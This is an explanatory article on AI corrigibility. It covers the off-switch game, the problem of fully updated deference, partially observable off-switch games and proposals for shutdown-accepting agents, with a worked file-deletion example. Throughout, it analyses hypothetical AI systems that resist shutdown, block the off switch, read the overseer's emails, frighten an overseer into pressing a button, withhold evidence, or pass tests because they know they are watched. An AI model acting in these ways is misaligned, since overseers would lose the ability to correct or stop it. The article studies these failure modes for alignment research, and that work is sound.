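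Designers can also make sure the assistant gains nothing from getting a particular answer. Suppose it earns 10 points for carrying out a delete request and only 6 for an archive request, because archiving takes longer. It would raise its expected score from 8.4 to 9.6, without helping anyone, by steering the overseer so that the chance of a delete request rises from 60% to 90%. If it earns 10 for either request, it gains nothing by steering. But equal rewards don't stop an assistant from influencing people by accident, and they can hide real differences between the options, such as the extra time archiving takes, that the overseer would want to know about.

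The most useful check before an irreversible action may be to ask the same question in a different form. After asking "Should I delete everything?", the assistant can ask, "Will anyone need these files next month?" An overseer who clicks yes to everything will contradict themselves, and the assistant should then leave the files alone. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small share of the questions when collecting ratings, to limit the extra effort.

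They also point out that consistency checks can't detect when a person consistently understands a word differently. If the overseer thinks "archive" means a private backup, but the assistant is about to move the files to a drive the whole company can read, every version of the question will get the same answer. The assistant would have to show the overseer where the files will go and who can open them there.

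## Does an AI that learns this way stay open to correction?

Even an assistant that asks careful questions can end up confident and wrong, and its overseer then needs to be able to stop it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. An AI that is still learning its goal from people has a reason to listen to them, but researchers disagree about whether that reason lasts once the AI has learned most of what it can.

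### Why an unsure AI would leave the off switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action worth U to a person. The robot wants what is best for the person but doesn't know U. It has three options:

1. It acts at once, bypassing the person, and scores U.
2. It announces the action and waits. The person either allows it, for a score of U, or switches the robot off, for a score of 0.
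3. It switches itself off, for a score of 0.

The robot's incentive to wait is the advantage of the second option over the better of the other two:

Δ = expected score from waiting − max(expected U, 0)

Suppose the only action the assistant is considering, leaving archiving aside for now, is deleting the whole folder. Deleting at once scores −34 on average. If the assistant announces the deletion and waits, an overseer who makes no mistakes allows it under D and stops it under A and P. Waiting therefore scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Not deleting scores 0, so the incentive to wait is 6 points.

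Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is best for them, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem about free information, because the robot learns from the person's decision which side of zero U is on. If the switch went off at random, the robot would never gain by waiting.

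Real overseers make mistakes. The last column of this table shows how often an overseer can make the wrong decision before waiting stops being the assistant's best option.

| Probability of D | Delete at once | Wait for a faultless overseer | Incentive to wait | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −34 | 6 | 6 | 13% |
| 0.90 | −1 | 9 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 1 | 9% |
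| 0.999 | 9.89 | 9.99 | 0.1 | 1% |

If the overseer errs more often than this, an assistant that is 60% sure of D switches itself off, while one that is 99.9% sure deletes the folder without waiting. Deleting it without waiting is right if the assistant's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The danger is that an assistant could be 99.9% sure without good reason.

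For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive:

Δ = σ² × (average rise in the chance of permission per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is large when the robot is unsure of U and the person's decisions depend closely on it. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

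Designers can't solve the problem just by keeping the robot unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra doubt strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and its usefulness falls further when it has more actions to choose from.

### The problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), regards this as a basic flaw in relying on uncertainty and calls it the problem of fully updated deference.

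*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch, so the AI concludes that blue was wrong. If the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, guessing between the other two scores 0.5 on average, and so does making half of each. Letting people switch it off is better if they would score more than 0.5 on their own. If thousands of possibilities were left, a guess would be worth almost nothing, and even clumsy human efforts would do better.

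But the AI can also block the switch, find out which of the two products people prefer, and make that one. This scores just under 1, because the penalties for learning and resisting are small. If people wanted neither product, the AI still makes one of them, because it only found out which of the two they prefer.

The same calculation applies to the folder. Suppose the assistant could read the overseer's emails and learn from them whether to delete it, with a 1% chance of error. If the assistant waits for an overseer who errs 5% of the time, it scores 6 − 46 × 0.05 = 3.7. If it ignores the off switch, reads the emails and then decides, it scores 6 − 46 × 0.01 = 5.54. The assistant gains by bypassing the overseer even while it is only 60% sure of D, because it expects to learn more from the emails.

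*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints arguments by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares from 2025. It describes the extreme case, in which an AI works out what its learning rule would eventually conclude, adopts that conclusion at once, and ignores "the frantically waving humans" who say the learning went wrong.

### When resistance would pay, and when it would do harm

People lose little when an AI stops deferring if its final account of what they want is right. A commenter in *Is CIRL a promising agenda* who likes assistance games agrees, saying the aim is an AI that does good things, whether or not it still defers after learning all it can. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch work, argues in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out the alternatives. If its best hypothesis were 0.1%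 off, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they would achieve alone.

Yudkowsky replies that every learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on a target far from what people value. Russell's figure also measures the error by the value lost, which assumes part of the answer. A list of hypotheses can be a nearly perfect description and still leave out a court order.

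The missing-hypothesis problem is especially awkward here. Archiving scores 4, 10 and 2 under D, A and P, while leaving the folder alone scores 0. However unsure the assistant is about these three hypotheses, it gains nothing by letting the overseer stop it from archiving. If the overseer would press stop by mistake 5% of the time, waiting for the overseer's decision lowers the expected score from 5.6 to 5.32. So when a court order is in force and the overseer needs to stop the archiving, the assistant has no reason to accept the stop, because it considers archiving the safest action.

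Uncertainty keeps an AI open to correction only on the matters it is uncertain about, so a catch-all hypothesis would help. If the assistant gave a 5% probability to "something else", under which archiving scores −100, then archiving at once would score 0.32. Waiting for the same overseer would score 4.8.

Yudkowsky's objection also requires the AI to foresee that it will learn more. A Bayesian can do this, even though it can't predict which way new evidence will shift its beliefs on average. Yudkowsky argues that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, possibly long before it is certain, and that it can foresee this point and protect itself in advance. REVOIR and similar methods look only one step ahead, so they wouldn't make such a plan. The objection applies to systems that plan much further ahead.

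Finally, the AI has to prefer staying on to being switched off. Russell points out that "do nothing and keep observing" is an action like any other. If the AI isn't sure that people would allow it, perhaps because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it has a reason to ask. Russell sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, but Yudkowsky is concerned about what the AI does after it finishes observing.

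An overseer may also shut the assistant down only briefly, to correct it and restart it ten minutes later. The assistant loses just those ten minutes if it expects the corrected version to do equally well by its present standards, but much more if it expects to come back with a goal that it now rates badly. Its incentive to resist is therefore strongest when its goal most needs correction. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* compares this to offering someone a pill that would make them want to commit murder. They would refuse it, even though they would be happy with their new wishes afterwards.

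### When each side knows something the other doesn't

An AI can have a reason to bypass people even if its goal is exactly right and the people are perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, shows this with a version of the off-switch game in which each side sees only part of the situation.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files and the AI writes code to do it. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the score for running the code. Not running it scores 0.

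| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best pair of policies, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Legacy code can do little harm, and the AI knows this but the user doesn't.

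Giving the user more information can make the AI wait for permission less often. In a second example, there are three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. When the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI does best by always waiting, and the average score is 1. When the user can see the whole number, the AI does best by running one type of code without asking, and the average rises to 1.33. Because the AI asks only about the other type, the user can infer the type from the request and safely approve it on version 1.1 as well as 2.0. If the AI waited every time, the user could not make that inference.

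Communication can help. If the AI in the first example could tell the user which type of code it had written, the user could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, there is always a best pair of policies in which it waits every time. This isn't guaranteed when communication is limited. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) constructs a game in which allowing the AI one extra message changes its best policy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

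Garber and colleagues don't know how often situations like these arise in practice. Their games last one round, and the assistant loses nothing by asking. Bypassing the user also raises the score that both sides share, so it is harmful only if that score leaves out something the user cares about, such as being consulted. The results still suggest that an assistant should send its overseer the evidence behind each request. It may have a reason to withhold that evidence, because users who don't consider why it is asking can make worse decisions when they have more information. Withholding it would resemble the observation interference that Emmons and colleagues studied.

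### Would a good scientist stay open to correction?

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, argues that scientific skill would protect a capable value learner, an AI that tries to learn what people want and act on it. To do research, an AI has to hold conflicting hypotheses and shift its confidence between them as evidence arrives. It has to devise experiments whose likely benefit outweighs their risk, and judge that risk under every plausible hypothesis, much as the assistant judged its test actions. It must also recognise where its models stop being reliable. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a misjudged action will usually make things worse, and the AI should therefore lean towards pessimism about unknowns. A value learner with these skills would also use them when working out what people want.

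In the comments on Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Dearnaley applies this to fully updated deference. Enough contrary evidence will change a good Bayesian's mind, however confident it has become, just as people would soon revise their beliefs if the sun stopped rising in the east. After about 30 bits of contrary evidence, the equivalent of a one-in-a-billion coincidence, a competent reasoner should suspect that it is missing a hypothesis, as physicists were before relativity. An AI that can't do this reasons worse than people do, so Dearnaley hopes people could outwit it. He thinks it is unreasonable to want an AI to defer forever to people who keep changing their answers.

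In the court-order example, the eight refusals in twenty gave only about 11 bits of evidence against A. At the same rate of refusals, the assistant would need about sixty questions to reach 30 bits. A good scientist would become suspicious much sooner, but an assistant that only applied Bayes' rule to its list of hypotheses would never look for a new one. Dearnaley's argument therefore depends on the AI becoming suspicious and looking for new hypotheses, as well as having accurate probabilities.

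The main reply is that skill at experiments doesn't give an AI the right aim. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* points out that even a permanently misaligned AI would try to learn what people value, because the knowledge would be useful to it. If training had taught the assistant to aim for clicks on "approve", becoming better at experiments would help it predict and obtain those clicks. Dearnaley accepts part of this, since he says the AI must already be nearly aligned and want to help.

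Gillen thinks this condition hides the difficulty, because he worries about errors that the AI wouldn't count as errors. He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can fix every leak they see and still know little about how the ship would hold up in the storm. An AI that wants to help is also guessing what its goals will be after it has redesigned itself and thought hard about them.

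One commenter asked why the AI couldn't notice such a change while it was happening and report it. Gillen agreed that it could if, for example, it gradually realised that it knew more than its overseer. But he expects most changes to be too quick, because an AI that sees a reason to drop a habit may drop it at once.

### An AI that is almost certain

Both sides accept that the AI's incentive to wait for the person in the off-switch game fades as it becomes sure what the person will decide. Russell says that an AI that is certain of the decision is indifferent between waiting and acting. Any disadvantage to waiting can then lead it to act first.

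They disagree about what the AI will be sure of and what it will do when someone objects. Suppose the assistant has become 99.995% sure that the overseer wants everything archived, and then the overseer presses stop.

Dearnaley would expect a competent assistant to add this to the eight refusals, suspect a missing hypothesis and pause. Russell would expect a well-designed prior to have included something like the court order, so the assistant would either know about it or be unsure enough to listen. Yudkowsky would expect an assistant with the wrong learning rule to attribute the stop to human error, or to have already disabled the button. Gillen would add that good behaviour in earlier tests proves little, because an AI that knows it is being tested can easily pass.

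*The Veto Variable* (2026) takes a position between these. It accepts that uncertainty can make an AI defer, but only if the AI's confidence is calibrated and the person's decisions are sensible enough to learn from. It also cites earlier work by Smitha Milli and others showing that when people aren't perfectly rational, an AI that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order.

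### Accepting a stop without being unsure

Several researchers have tried to make an AI accept correction for reasons other than uncertainty about its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that already tries to serve people, which nobody knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI with that goal accepts changes to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the AI a small set of separate reward functions and proves that these are enough to make it corrigible in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Veto Variable* describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs.

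*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but requires that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown don't depend on each other. A simpler design, described in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, shows why this matters. The AI scores its work by one rule until someone presses a button, and then by a second rule that rewards shutting down. If it expects 10 points from working and 5 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. A designer can rescale the second rule so that shutting down is also worth 10. But if a setback then cuts the value of working to 5, the AI has a reason to get the button pressed, for instance by frightening its overseer.

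Designers could also build in caution directly. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* suggests giving each of an AI's values a veto, so that a plan's score comes from the value that rates it lowest instead of from the average. If the folder assistant had learned both "tidy up" and "never delete what you can't restore", it would reject a permanent deletion however strongly the first value favoured it. But the AI would have to want to keep the veto rule, or it might remove the rule the next time it blocked a plan.
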